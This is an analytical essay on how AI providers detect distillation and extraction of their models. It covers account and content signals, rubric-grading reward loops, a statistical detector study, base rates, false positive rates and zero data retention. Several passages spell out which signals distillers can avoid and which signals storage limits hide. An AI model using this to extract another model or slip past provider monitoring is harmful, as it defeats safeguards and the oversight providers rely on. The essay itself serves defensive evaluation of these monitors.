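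Anthropic looks for content that matches what is most valuable for training. Besides mathematics, science and coding, the Frontier Model Forum lists general reasoning and the interpretation of images and diagrams. It says distillers ask for labels on pictures, or have the model draw a graph and then analyse it. Looking for these subjects would at least exclude the insurer. But the NSA, CISA and FBI give a much longer list of what Chinese companies took. They say DeepSeek targeted legal work and occupational writing, and Alibaba targeted customer service dialogue. A shop that has Claude draft replies to complaints all day also produces customer service dialogue. As distillers target more kinds of work, the subject of a request is weaker evidence of who sent it.

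A mismatch between the subject of the requests and the customer's business is better evidence of extraction. A provider should ask a furniture retailer why it is sending olympiad mathematics, but needn't ask a school publisher. This comparison requires knowing something about the customer, so it works poorly for a new account with only a name and a card number.

Requests for reasoning come closest to what distillers want, but evaluators also often make them to find the step where a model went wrong, and academics to study how models reach conclusions. An insurer that has to justify refusing a claim will ask for reasons too. DeepSeek's requests for the reasoning behind a finished response look more distinctive, because most people who already have an answer don't need the working. However, a textbook publisher with an answer key may want worked solutions for the teacher's edition.

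The Frontier Model Forum describes a related method in which the distiller supplies a chain of reasoning and asks the model to criticise and improve it. Tutoring software makes similar requests about pupils' homework. To tell the two apart, the provider can look at whether a pupil or a model wrote the reasoning. Pupils make spelling mistakes and skip steps, whereas a student model's attempts tend to be fluent, uniform and wrong in similar ways. Evaluation teams also submit model-written reasoning, so this check doesn't distinguish them from distillers.

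Trying to obtain reasoning that a provider deliberately hides is much stronger evidence of extraction than asking for an explanation. OpenAI says this happened in July, and no insurer or publisher needs the hidden reasoning. Security researchers might still want it. Johnson reports that outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar weakness in August, and their tests may well have looked hostile at the time. Providers can usually distinguish such researchers because they take little, since a few successful attempts are enough to show that the weakness exists, and because they report it.

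Some extraction uses only ordinary questions, without asking the provider's model to show its reasoning or grade answers. In another method on the Frontier Model Forum's list, the distiller sends the same prompts to the teacher and the student, and trains a third model to tell their answers apart. The student then learns to produce answers that the third model can't distinguish from the teacher's.

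### Rubric grading as a reward and as a measurement

Anthropic says DeepSeek sent Claude grading tasks, using it as a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers during training). Evaluation teams also send grading tasks, and a single task can be identical in both cases.

For the train problem, a rubric, or marking scheme, might give two points for the method, two for the arithmetic and one for the unit. Another model has written four answers, and Claude marks them 5, 4, 2 and 1.

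An evaluation team adds these up, gets 12 points out of a possible 20, and enters 60 percent in a table. A laboratory that is training the other model uses the same four marks differently. In one common form of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, it subtracts the average mark from each:

$$A_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

$s_i$ is the mark for answer $i$, $n$ is the number of answers, and $A_i$ is how far that mark is above or below the average. The average is 3, so the four values of $A_i$ are +2, +1, −1 and −2. The training program makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, then has the student write new ones, so the student learns from Claude's judgement without copying Claude's text.

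Grading requests from an evaluation team and from a training loop differ over time. An evaluation team grades a finished model's answers and stops. In a training loop, the student model changes after every round, so the provider keeps receiving new answers to the same questions, and their scores rise if the training works. A provider that can compare requests over several weeks could look for that rise.

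Developers also test unfinished models. A team that checks its model at 20 stages of training, with 500 questions each time, will send 10,000 answers whose marks rise in the same way. A training loop usually needs far more grading. With 10,000 questions and 16 answers to each, a single pass takes 160,000 gradings. The number of answers per question isn't decisive by itself, since the benchmark run described above has 15 for every question. But those 15 come from an unchanging model, so their average mark should stay flat. Many answers per question together with steadily rising marks are a reasonable sign of training, and I would trust that combination more than the wording of any rubric.

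Training a model with Claude's scores as the reward isn't always extraction, even when the training is proven. A shop might do this to build a private model that drafts replies to its own customers, and its contract determines whether that is allowed. Anthropic hasn't published how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were grading tasks, or how it ruled out that some were ordinary evaluation. A laboratory that trains a model also has to test it, so DeepSeek was probably using Claude for both.

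### How the accounts behave

Templates, subject matter, requests for reasoning and rubrics are content signals, which a provider can find only by examining the prompts. The other signals come from account records, such as payment details, and from usage records, such as the number of requests, the time of each request and the model that answered it.

The agencies' advisory lists round-the-clock automated activity as one of its indicators, according to CyberInsider. This signal is almost useless for a business account on the API, because batch jobs often run overnight, when nobody has to wait for them, and a 25-hour benchmark run continues through the night. It is more useful for a subscription sold to one person, who is unlikely to be active around the clock. But a subscriber may leave a coding agent working until morning, so the provider would want to check whether the activity continues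 for weeks without a gap.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. Most businesses start with a trial and increase their usage gradually. But a benchmark team that opens an account for one project may reach the maximum on the first day, and so may a company moving a working product from another provider. The provider can ask these customers for evidence of earlier work, such as published results or bills from the previous provider.

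Academics and start-ups have a harder time showing that their use is legitimate. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. A doctoral student with a new university account therefore signs up through a route the provider already distrusts. An address on the university's own domain helps, as does a supervisor the provider can reach by email.

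Another signal is usage that doesn't match what the customer pays for. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which saved money. According to CyberInsider, the agencies' indicators include enterprise-scale traffic from consumer subscriptions and accounts used from several internet addresses. The mismatch signal applies mainly to flat-rate plans, because API customers who pay per request can't really use more than they have bought.

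A small research group may share one subscription, and a single traveller can connect from several IP addresses in a day. Simultaneous sessions in different cities are harder to explain, but they show only that people are sharing an account. That may break the provider's rules whether or not anyone is training a model, and the provider can enforce those rules without accusing the customer of extraction.

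Shared payment details and infrastructure help identify extraction because they connect accounts that look harmless separately. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It took this as a sign of load balancing, or spreading work over many accounts to increase throughput, improve reliability and avoid detection. But legitimate customers also want throughput and reliability, and their accounts may share payment details too. A large company's finance office may pay for each department's separate account, and a university may put 30 laboratories on one purchasing card.

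Providers can also check whether a customer has disclosed that its accounts are connected. The university's laboratories all say they belong to the university. If 30 accounts share a card and a list of prompts but claim to be 30 unrelated businesses, somebody is lying, which legitimate projects seldom need to do. The same test applies to the two-week-old account with 300,000 physics problems. On its own, it could well belong to a textbook publisher. If 40 other new accounts use the same card and each sends a different chapter of the same problem list, that explanation becomes much less likely.

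Resellers and aggregators make account signals harder to interpret because their service puts many unrelated people behind one payment method and a few internet addresses. Someone in an unsupported country who uses a grey-market reseller to get homework help may show all the same account signals as a distiller. Concealment can establish that the access was unauthorised here, but the provider still needs the content of the requests to show extraction.

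The last signal is a rapid switch to a new model. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to SecureWorld, which also lists frequent switching between models as an indicator, the agencies took this as evidence that the company was watching providers closely and had its systems ready. Benchmark teams also switch to new models quickly, because readers want scores on the day of a release, and they use many models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models that the advisory says Moonshot distilled, and a good public leaderboard covers more.

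A benchmark team has to send a new model the same questions it sent the old one, or the scores won't be comparable. Repeating questions across models therefore supports an innocent explanation, although a distiller may also resend old questions to get better answers. Scores that appear on a public page a few days later are stronger evidence, because the provider can compare them with the traffic.

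### The signals against the four groups

Providers haven't published how often their legitimate customers show each signal, so the ratings below are estimates based on what each kind of work requires.

| Signal | Source | Batch jobs | Benchmark teams | Academics | Synthetic data | What helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High volume | Account | Usual | Usual | Sometimes | Usual | A total that the customer can explain |
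| Repeated templates | Content | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | The same template in supposedly unrelated accounts |
| Narrow focus or systematic coverage | Content | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Whether the subject fits the customer's work |
| Requests for reasoning | Content | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usual | Sometimes | Attempts to get reasoning that the provider hides |
| Grading against a rubric | Content | Rare | Usual | Sometimes | Sometimes | Many new answers per question, with rising marks |
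| Round-the-clock use | Account | Usual | Usual | Sometimes | Usual | Whether the plan is meant for one person |
| Full use from a new account | Account | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | A history with another provider, or a known project |
| Usage out of line with the subscription | Account | Rare | Rare | Sometimes | Rare | Simultaneous sessions in different places |
| Shared payment or infrastructure | Account | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rare | Whether the customer disclosed the connection |
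| Rapid switch to a new model | Account | Rare | Usual | Sometimes | Sometimes | The same questions sent to older models, and published scores |

Makers of synthetic data use rubrics to filter out poor examples. For example, they might generate 50,000 complaints, have the model grade each one for realism, and keep the best half. The model normally grades each complaint once, so this doesn't produce the long series of new answers that a training loop does.

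The number of signals an account shows is a poor basis for deciding whom to investigate, because signals with the same cause are not independent evidence. On the day of a model release, a benchmark team will usually show six of the ten signals, all because it is running a script through a list of questions. A user in OpenAI's July case, who made four requests in two days, might have shown only one or two.

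The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend searching for the same activity at several providers, but this can also flag legitimate users. A distiller may spread its requests over Claude, GPT and Gemini to avoid notice, while a benchmark team sends identical questions to all three to compare them. If the providers exchange lists of suspicious prompts, the benchmark team could be among the first matches.

Undisclosed links between accounts are the best signal in the table, because legitimate work rarely produces them. But they are signs of deception, and a distiller doesn't have to deceive anyone. A start-up that registers under its own name, pays with its own card and trains a competing model on the answers would show none of the account signals except perhaps volume. Only the content could reveal the extraction, and it might look like any other company's synthetic data work.

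### What the providers' attributions leave unpublished

Anthropic says it attributed the three extraction campaigns "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The content of the prompts may have helped Anthropic notice the campaigns, but the company identified the laboratories mainly from account data.

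Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic hasn't said what the metadata contained. It could be anything from an email address to a computer name, and some of these are much easier to fake than others. Anthropic also hasn't published the dates of the campaigns, the number of accounts behind the DeepSeek and MiniMax campaigns, or the share of the 16 million exchanges that it thinks were used for training.

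OpenAI published even less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working for Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and the company declined to add any "for security reasons". That is reasonable, because distillers would change whatever gave them away. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the 15,000 suspicious users belonged to the cluster, or what the others were doing.

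The agencies' advisory covers more companies and names many more models, but some of its details are inconsistent. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek drew on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI released it for anyone to download under a permissive licence, so distilling it is authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition. These slips suggest that the agencies listed models Chinese companies had used without checking whether each use was forbidden, though they don't show that the main accusation is wrong. SecureWorld adds that the advisory offers no direct evidence for its claim that the Chinese government probably knew.

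These gaps matter more for public accusations than for daily enforcement, because a provider can close a fraudulent account without naming a laboratory. For ordinary customers, it matters more that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how many accounts showed the same signals but turned out to be legitimate.

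## Setting the alarm: error rates and base rates

A provider has to decide how strong its signals must be before an analyst looks at an account. To choose that threshold well, it needs to know how often legitimate traffic would cross it. The most detailed public figures come from the detector that Liu and colleagues released in June 2026, which judges windows of traffic using only the text of the requests.

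### Turning 1,500 requests into one score

The first step is to run every request through an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. The list works like a position on a map. Two questions about train speeds are close together, and a complaint about a bank card is far from both.

The detector then takes a window of 1,500 incoming requests and compares it with an equally large batch of past requests that the provider believes to be legitimate. It uses a standard statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two groups of points are:

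$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b}\big[k(p_a,p_b) + k(w_a,w_b)\big] - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{a,b} k(p_a,w_b)$$

Each $p$ is a past request, each $w$ is a request in the new window, and $n$ is the size of each batch, here 1,500. The function $k$ gives the similarity of two requests, which is 1 if they are at the same point and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity among the past requests to the average similarity among the new ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a past request and a new one.

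In an invented example, past requests have an average similarity of 0.50 to each other. A new window of the same kind of traffic would also average 0.50, both internally and against past requests, so its score is 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0. A window of near-identical physics problems might average 0.80 internally but only 0.45 against past requests, for a score of 0.80 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.40. Because any single batch of past traffic may be unusual, the detector compares the window with 20 batches and averages the scores.

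To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues drew two batches from past legitimate requests and computed the MMD between them. They did this 1,000 times and put the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. This is practical, since a provider has plenty of past traffic but rarely has labelled attacks. However, the procedure uses no information about extraction, so the detector measures how much a window of requests differs from past traffic, whatever the reason.

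A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5 percent of legitimate windows, and the detector flags 5.3 percent when it compares each window with only one past batch. With 20 batches the rate drops to 0.3 percent, probably because an average fluctuates less than a single comparison, while the threshold still comes from single comparisons. A provider therefore has to measure its false positive rate on legitimate traffic kept out of the calibration instead of inferring it from the chosen percentile. Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset for this.

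### What the detector caught

The study uses fourteen pairs of datasets, each with one source of attack requests and one of normal requests. The normal requests include film reviews, news items, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions people had asked a chatbot. The attack requests come from four published extraction methods. For each pair, Liu and colleagues built 50 windows of normal traffic, 50 of pure attack traffic and 50 at each of four mixtures of the two. They ran the whole experiment three times, each with a different random draw of the data.

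| Attack requests in the window | Windows flagged, average of all pairs | Windows flagged, worst pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 51.3% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a 5 percent share, 75 of the 1,500 requests in a window are attacks. The detector caught all of these windows in two of the pairs but only 4 percent of them in two others, where the attack requests were close in meaning to the normal ones. The 59 percent average therefore describes few of the pairs well.

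A provider can catch more of these diluted windows by lowering the threshold. On five of the pairs, moving it from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at the 5 percent share from 74.4 to 83.6 percent, but also raised the false positive rate from zero to 1.6 percent. Another statistic in the comparison, Mahalanobis distance, caught 70.5 percent of windows at that share across all fourteen pairs but flagged 14.2 percent of normal windows. I can't see how a provider with millions of windows a day could use it.

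Window size matters even more. With 100 requests per window, detection at the 5 percent share fell from 74.4 to 1.2 percent. Large windows are a problem in cases like OpenAI's in July, where the average user sent four suspicious prompts in two days. It would take about 375 such users to fill one window of 1,500, and a flag on that window would not identify any one of them. A flag on a reseller's traffic would not show who was responsible either, and if 75 requests in the window are extraction, the other 1,425 come from people who have done nothing wrong.

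The results for the individual pairs imply that the 0.3 percent rate comes from only six false alarms in 2,100 normal windows (14 pairs × 50 windows × 3 seeds). Even if the windows were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.6 percent. But the windows weren't independent, because they shared questions. SQuAD, one of the question sets, has a little over 100,000 questions. A fifth of that is about 20,000, and 50 windows of 1,500 need 75,000, so the same questions must appear in several windows. The false-alarm rate was 1.1 percent in a separate run that also used a clean reference pool, and 1.7 percent with one of the other embedding models.

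### Results that didn't transfer

Liu and colleagues also tried older detectors in their original form. PRADA, published in 2019, looks for irregular distances between successive queries. Its developers tested it on attacks against image classifiers and reported that it caught every attack with no false positives. On text requests, it flagged 51.6 percent of legitimate users' streams and 49.0 percent of attackers' streams, which is slightly worse than flagging streams at random. The false positive rate of SEAT, another detector built for images, rose from below 0.05 percent to 14.3 percent.

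(PRADA does better after adaptation to text windows and recalibration on normal traffic, with a false positive rate of 7.3 percent. It's still far behind MMD.)

PRADA and SEAT presumably reported correct error rates for image queries, but those rates didn't hold for text. The 0.3 percent rate could likewise fail to hold for a provider's real traffic, which looks little like film reviews and quiz questions. The tested attacks also look little like recent campaigns. Anthropic says the three campaigns it disclosed in February all targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, in which a model works through a long task and calls other software along the way. Liu and colleagues say they didn't test tool use or conversations of several turns.

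### The customers missing from the test

The larger problem is that the test includes only the legitimate traffic that is easiest to accept. In each pair, the normal test windows come from the same dataset as the past traffic, so a detector whose past traffic consists of film reviews is tested on whether it accepts more film reviews. It nearly always does, which is worth knowing, since a detector that failed here would be useless.

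The insurer with ten years of claims letters is a harder case. If the provider's past traffic is a general mixture of chat, code and office work, 1,500 claims letters with the same instruction will closely resemble each other but hardly resemble that mixture, like the physics problems with the invented score of 0.40. The detector would probably flag every window the insurer sends, since Liu and colleagues' figure of 100 percent for pure attack windows shows how reliably the method picks up a window full of unfamiliar text.

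Attack traffic in the study's datasets can closely resemble legitimate use. In one pair, the normal traffic is plain SQuAD questions, and the attack traffic is SQuAD material inside a fixed template. The detector caught all of these attack windows, even at a 5 percent share. But a team that runs SQuAD as a benchmark also puts the questions into a template, so that software can mark the answers. SQuAD questions are also the normal traffic in two other pairs. The study labels a SQuAD prompt as normal or as an attack according to the dataset it came from, but a provider's traffic has no such label.

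One remedy is to compare each customer with its own past or with similar customers. The insurer's letters would look normal beside last month's. This helps with established customers, but new accounts, which most need judging, have no past. Comparing a customer with its own past would also miss one that has been distilling since its first day, because the distillation would look normal.

That last case is an example of contamination, which Liu and colleagues tested by mixing attack requests into the supposedly legitimate past traffic. At 1 percent contamination, the detector still flagged only 1.1 percent of normal windows, but its detection rate for windows with a 5 percent attack share fell from 59.7 to 31.0 percent. At 5 percent contamination, it flagged 62.7 percent of normal windows and only 0.3 percent of those attack windows. At 10 percent contamination, it flagged 93.9 percent of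 normal windows.

This result is strange, but it follows from the method. If 5 percent of past traffic is extraction, a window with 5 percent extraction matches the past, and a clean window looks unusual. Windows of pure attack traffic remained easy to detect throughout.

Extraction is unlikely to make up 5 percent of a provider's total traffic, but it might make up that much of a narrow slice. Suppose a provider builds a separate reference pool for customers who send advanced mathematics, so that it stops flagging school publishers. Distillers also want advanced mathematics, so their share of this pool will be higher than their share of all traffic. The more closely a reference pool fits an unusual group of customers, the more important it is to check those customers first. Liu and colleagues sensibly recommend starting from trusted traffic and controlling what enters the pool later, but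 a person has to decide whom to trust before any statistical comparison can be made.

### One customer and a thousand windows

Even if 0.3 percent were the right rate for every customer, it would apply to each window separately, and heavy users fill many windows. As an illustration, take a customer with a legitimate job of 1.5 million requests. The job fills 1,000 windows, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

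$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.95$$

if errors in different windows are independent. On average the customer would set off three alarms. For the account with 300,000 physics problems, which fills 200 windows, the chance is about 45 percent. A provider that opened an investigation after any single alarm would end up investigating nearly all of its largest customers.

The provider could instead wait for ten alarms before acting. If errors are independent, a legitimate customer with 1,000 windows has only about a 0.1 percent chance of setting off that many. A customer sending only extraction queries would set off an alarm in every window, so a threshold of ten would separate the two almost perfectly.

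Independence is a bad assumption here because the insurer's windows all contain the same kind of letter under the same instruction. If the detector wrongly flags one, it will probably flag the rest. In the extreme case, 0.3 percent of legitimate customers have all 1,000 of their windows flagged and the others have none. The average rate across all windows is the same as before, but a particular customer's chance of setting off any alarm falls from 95 percent to 0.3 percent.

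That record is closer to a single piece of evidence that the detector has counted 1,000 times, though an analyst may mistake it for overwhelming evidence. The analyst learns more from one flag based on something else, such as undisclosed links to other accounts, than from another 500 windows of the same letters.

### Few distillers among many accounts

When an analyst opens a flagged account, the question is how likely it is to be extraction. This is the detector's precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all accounts that belong to distillers before anyone runs a test. If $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, all counted by account, then

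$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

As a second example, suppose a provider has 300,000 accounts, of which 150 belong to distillers. The detector catches 90 percent of those, or 135. It also flags 0.3 percent of the other 299,850, or about 900. Only 13 percent of the approximately 1,035 flagged accounts belong to distillers. The table varies the other assumptions and keeps the detection rate at 90 percent.

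| Distillers' accounts among 300,000 | False positive rate, by account | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 135 | About 900 | 13% |
| 150 | 0.1% | 135 | About 300 | 31% |
| 150 | 0.01% | 135 | About 30 | 82% |
| 24,000 | 0.3% | 21,600 | About 830 | 96% |

The last row uses the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February to show how much the result depends on the base rate. With that many distillers' accounts, a detector that was nearly useless for automatic bans becomes quite reliable. Neither row is an estimate for a real company, since that would also require the total number of accounts. Anthropic's 24,000 accounts belonged to three campaigns, so the base rate is arguably very high if one counts accounts and close to zero if one counts the organisations behind them.

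A provider under heavy attack has a high base rate, so most of its flags will be correct, which is a fair argument for strict enforcement. But the number of wrongly flagged accounts hardly changes between the first row and the last, so honest customers are little safer. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are worth an analyst's review. An honest customer's risk of being flagged is the false positive rate, which may be far higher than average for customers whose work looks unusual.

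A provider that can't reach a false positive rate of 0.01 percent with one test can apply a second test to the flagged accounts. Suppose the second test catches 90 percent of the distillers among the 1,035 accounts in the first row and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. That leaves about 122 distillers and 45 honest customers, a precision of 73 percent. A 5 percent false positive rate would be far too high for the full 300,000 accounts, but it is low enough for a group in which 13 percent are already distillers. The second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both tests flag repeated templates, the second will wrongly flag most of the same honest customers.

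### Anthropic's figure of under 0.1 percent

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a false positive rate for a system in actual use. That rate and the 0.3 percent in the academic study measure different things, so Anthropic's much lower figure doesn't mean its system performs better.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the error rate of under 0.1 percent for a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. According to the article, the classifier runs on Anthropic's main commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and its error rate is close to that of the safeguard against helping with biological weapons. The figure therefore doesn't cover a customer who collects a million ordinary answers and trains a rival model on them, and it isn't the error rate of Anthropic's account bans.

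Anthropic has explained the two-stage design for its constitutional classifiers, which look for attempts to get harmful help from Claude. A first classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only the ones it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flagged exchange is checked again before anything is refused. In an invented example where the first stage flags 5 percent of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 1 percent of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percent. A rate below 0.1 percent is therefore plausible for such a system.

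It's also more believable for this task than it would be for extraction in general. A reviewer can often tell from a request whether it tries to obtain hidden reasoning, but can't tell whether somebody will train on the answer. This makes errors easier to count, but it may also change the definition of an error. A security researcher who probes the safeguard with good intentions is a legitimate customer, yet if Anthropic labels requests by what they attempt, blocking that researcher is recorded as a correct result.

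Neither 许 nor Radar Digital says what unit the figure uses, what traffic it was measured on or how Anthropic decided which flags were false. Since the classifier blocks requests, the figure probably means that it wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. A window of 1,500 legitimate requests would then contain up to 1.5 false flags on average. If a provider treated any window with a flagged request as suspicious, it could flag as many as 78 percent of legitimate windows, compared with 0.3 percent for Liu and colleagues' detector. Anthropic's classifier is meant to stop single requests, so this difference doesn't make it worse. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, likewise treats resistance to reasoning extraction and detection of campaigns as separate measurements.

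The accounts by 许 and Radar Digital also give no detection rate for the classifier. Without one, a low false positive rate is little evidence that the classifier works, since a classifier that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. Anthropic reports that its new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent, but this is the combined effect of several measures. Radar Digital adds that the figure is based on Anthropic's own estimates of how much reasoning distillers extracted.

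Four days later, another Anthropic team reported its results more fully in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Its monitor has Claude assess the safety of each conversation after responding, and looks for misuse generally rather than extraction in particular. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. That rate is much more useful to a reader than the 0.1 percent figure, even though it is ten times as high, because the paper states the unit (a conversation), the detection rate and the standard of comparison. The weakness is that this standard is another classifier, so the results measure agreement between two automatic systems, and both could misjudge the same customer.

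A legitimate job of a million requests could lose far more than 1,000 of them, because errors almost certainly don't fall evenly across customers. A batch job uses one template, and if the classifier wrongly flags that template as an attempt to extract reasoning, it will do so repeatedly.

Suppose 0.5 percent of all legitimate requests come from customers whose prompts ask for a lot of reasoning, such as evaluators, makers of tutoring software and the researchers who told a model to output only its reasoning process. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 10 percent of their requests and 0.01 percent of everyone else's. The overall rate is

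$$0.005 \times 0.10 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0006$$

or 0.06 percent, comfortably within Anthropic's figure. An insurer in the majority would lose about 100 requests out of a million and might never notice. An evaluation team in the minority would lose 100,000.

These numbers are invented too, and Anthropic's errors may be spread much more evenly, but the overall error rate can't show whether they are. This matters financially because Anthropic charges for blocked requests only in categories where it records a rate below 0.1 percent. If the category is broad enough, the evaluation team pays for its 100,000 blocked requests because of an average drawn mostly from other customers' traffic. A provider could find customers like this team by ranking accounts by the share of their requests it blocks and reading a sample from the top of the list, which will include both the worst distillers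 and the legitimate customers it most often blocks by mistake.

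## Detecting extraction when prompts may not be stored

A detector that compares 1,500 requests with past traffic needs the text of those requests, or something computed from it. Providers normally have the text because they store prompts and answers for about a month to look for abuse. Under zero data retention (ZDR), they agree to discard both once they have answered. Hospitals, banks and law firms ask for ZDR because their prompts contain other people's confidential information, but it would also help a distiller avoid detection.

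### What providers store, and for how long

By default, OpenAI logs prompts, answers and classifier results for most uses of its API, and deletes them within 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. An extraction inquiry could plausibly count as protecting its services, though that is an inference. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also gives 30 days as the standard setting, but it states elsewhere that Anthropic doesn't retain conversations by default, except for certain new models. Microsoft does its own abuse monitoring on Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. It classifies harmful text and images and looks for recurring behaviour that suggests a customer is breaking its code of conduct.

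Customers need approval to opt out. OpenAI offers two exemptions, Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR). Both keep customer content out of the abuse logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring still allows features that store content, such as the Responses API, which keeps answers for at least 30 days by default. ZDR turns off that storage too. Anthropic grants ZDR one organisation at a time, through its sales team. According to a support-forum reply in Microsoft's *Zero Data Retention on Azure Open AI DataZone LLM Deployments*, Azure customers may get full or partial ZDR, and they usually can't tell which from the approval notice.

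Even an approved customer has ZDR only for certain features:

| What the customer sends | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Ordinary requests under ZDR | Not stored, except images that may show child abuse | Not stored, except flagged content, for up to 2 years |
| Batch jobs, even with ZDR | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Uploaded files, even with ZDR | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |

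The batch row applies to the insurer with ten years of claims letters. If it submits them as a batch job, the letters stay on the provider's servers for a while and could in principle show what the job was. But Anthropic's newest form of ZDR doesn't allow batch jobs, so the insurer has to send the letters as ordinary requests. Anthropic then sees a night of automated traffic and has no stored letters to explain it.

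ZDR also interferes with distillation that OpenAI permits. The Model Distillation product that OpenAI launched in 2024 relies on stored answers, and ZDR disables that storage. A customer who wants to distill from stored answers would have to turn ZDR off for the project, and OpenAI allows customers to do this.

### One request through a ZDR account

Suppose the account with 300,000 physics problems has ZDR. Each request arrives with a key that identifies the account, and automated systems check the exchange. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says its existing ZDR safeguards evaluate every interaction, but only one at a time. The provider returns the answer and discards the text. It might keep only a one-line record of the request, showing the account, the time, the model, 60 input tokens, 500 output tokens, and that nothing was flagged.

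That line is invented, but providers do keep records of this kind. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR to enforce its Usage Policy. OpenAI separates customer content from what it calls system data, which includes account details, billing information and usage statistics. API customers pay by the token, so the billing records presumably include token counts. The whole physics job would total 18 million input tokens and 150 million output tokens. That ratio is enough to rule out a labelling job, but a bank that generates test complaints would have a similar one.

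OpenAI also counts a structured output schema as system data. A schema is a form that tells the model which fields to fill in, such as "problem", "full working" and "final answer". Anthropic caches schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, even under ZDR. One schema is weak evidence of extraction, since a textbook publisher could use the same three fields. But if 40 supposedly unrelated accounts use the same elaborate schema, a provider could connect them without reading any prompts. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic does this isn't public.

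The table applies the same reasoning to the signals that separate extraction from legitimate work. Its entries are inferred from the companies' data policies, since neither company has published which records it uses against distillers.

| Signal | Without stored text | What the provider can still use |
|---|---|---|
| High volume, round-the-clock use, switches to new models | Survives | Usage records |
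| Shared payment details | Survives | Billing and account records |
| Long answers to short prompts | Survives | Token counts |
| Attempts to get hidden reasoning | Survives | Classifier results for each request |
| The same template in many accounts | Mostly lost | Shared schemas, if the accounts use any |
| Subject matter | Mostly lost | A topic label, if a classifier assigns one in time |
| Many graded answers with rising marks | Lost | Token counts and timing |
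| Drift from past traffic | Partly lost | Running totals, if the agreement allows them |

Undisclosed links between accounts were the best signal of extraction. Providers find these links mostly through account records, so zero data retention (ZDR) does little to hide them. ZDR does much more to hide extraction by an openly registered start-up, because only the content of its requests could reveal that it is training a rival model.

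A provider can learn more from the text before discarding it. Anthropic's self-assessment monitor has Claude judge each conversation after responding, and could in principle leave only a score once the text is discarded. But it judges one conversation at a time, and a single physics problem isn't evidence of extraction.

### Losing the text

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that providers have to store data long enough to compare it across time and accounts, because they can't catch sophisticated misuse by analysing each interaction and discarding it immediately. For example, a provider that discards each answer can't see marks rising from one answer to the next, which would point to a training loop.

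The provider also can't have a person review the prompts. With stored text, an analyst could read 50 of the physics problems and perhaps recognise a school syllabus. Under ZDR the analyst has token counts instead, which are easy to interpret as confirmation if the account is already under suspicion.

Selective retention can also make appeals harder. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years despite ZDR (see the table on retention periods). If its classifiers flag 40 of the 300,000 problems, it may keep those 40 but not the other 299,960, which could show that the work was an ordinary textbook. The provider would then have only the evidence against the customer, and the customer would need its own copies to supply the rest.

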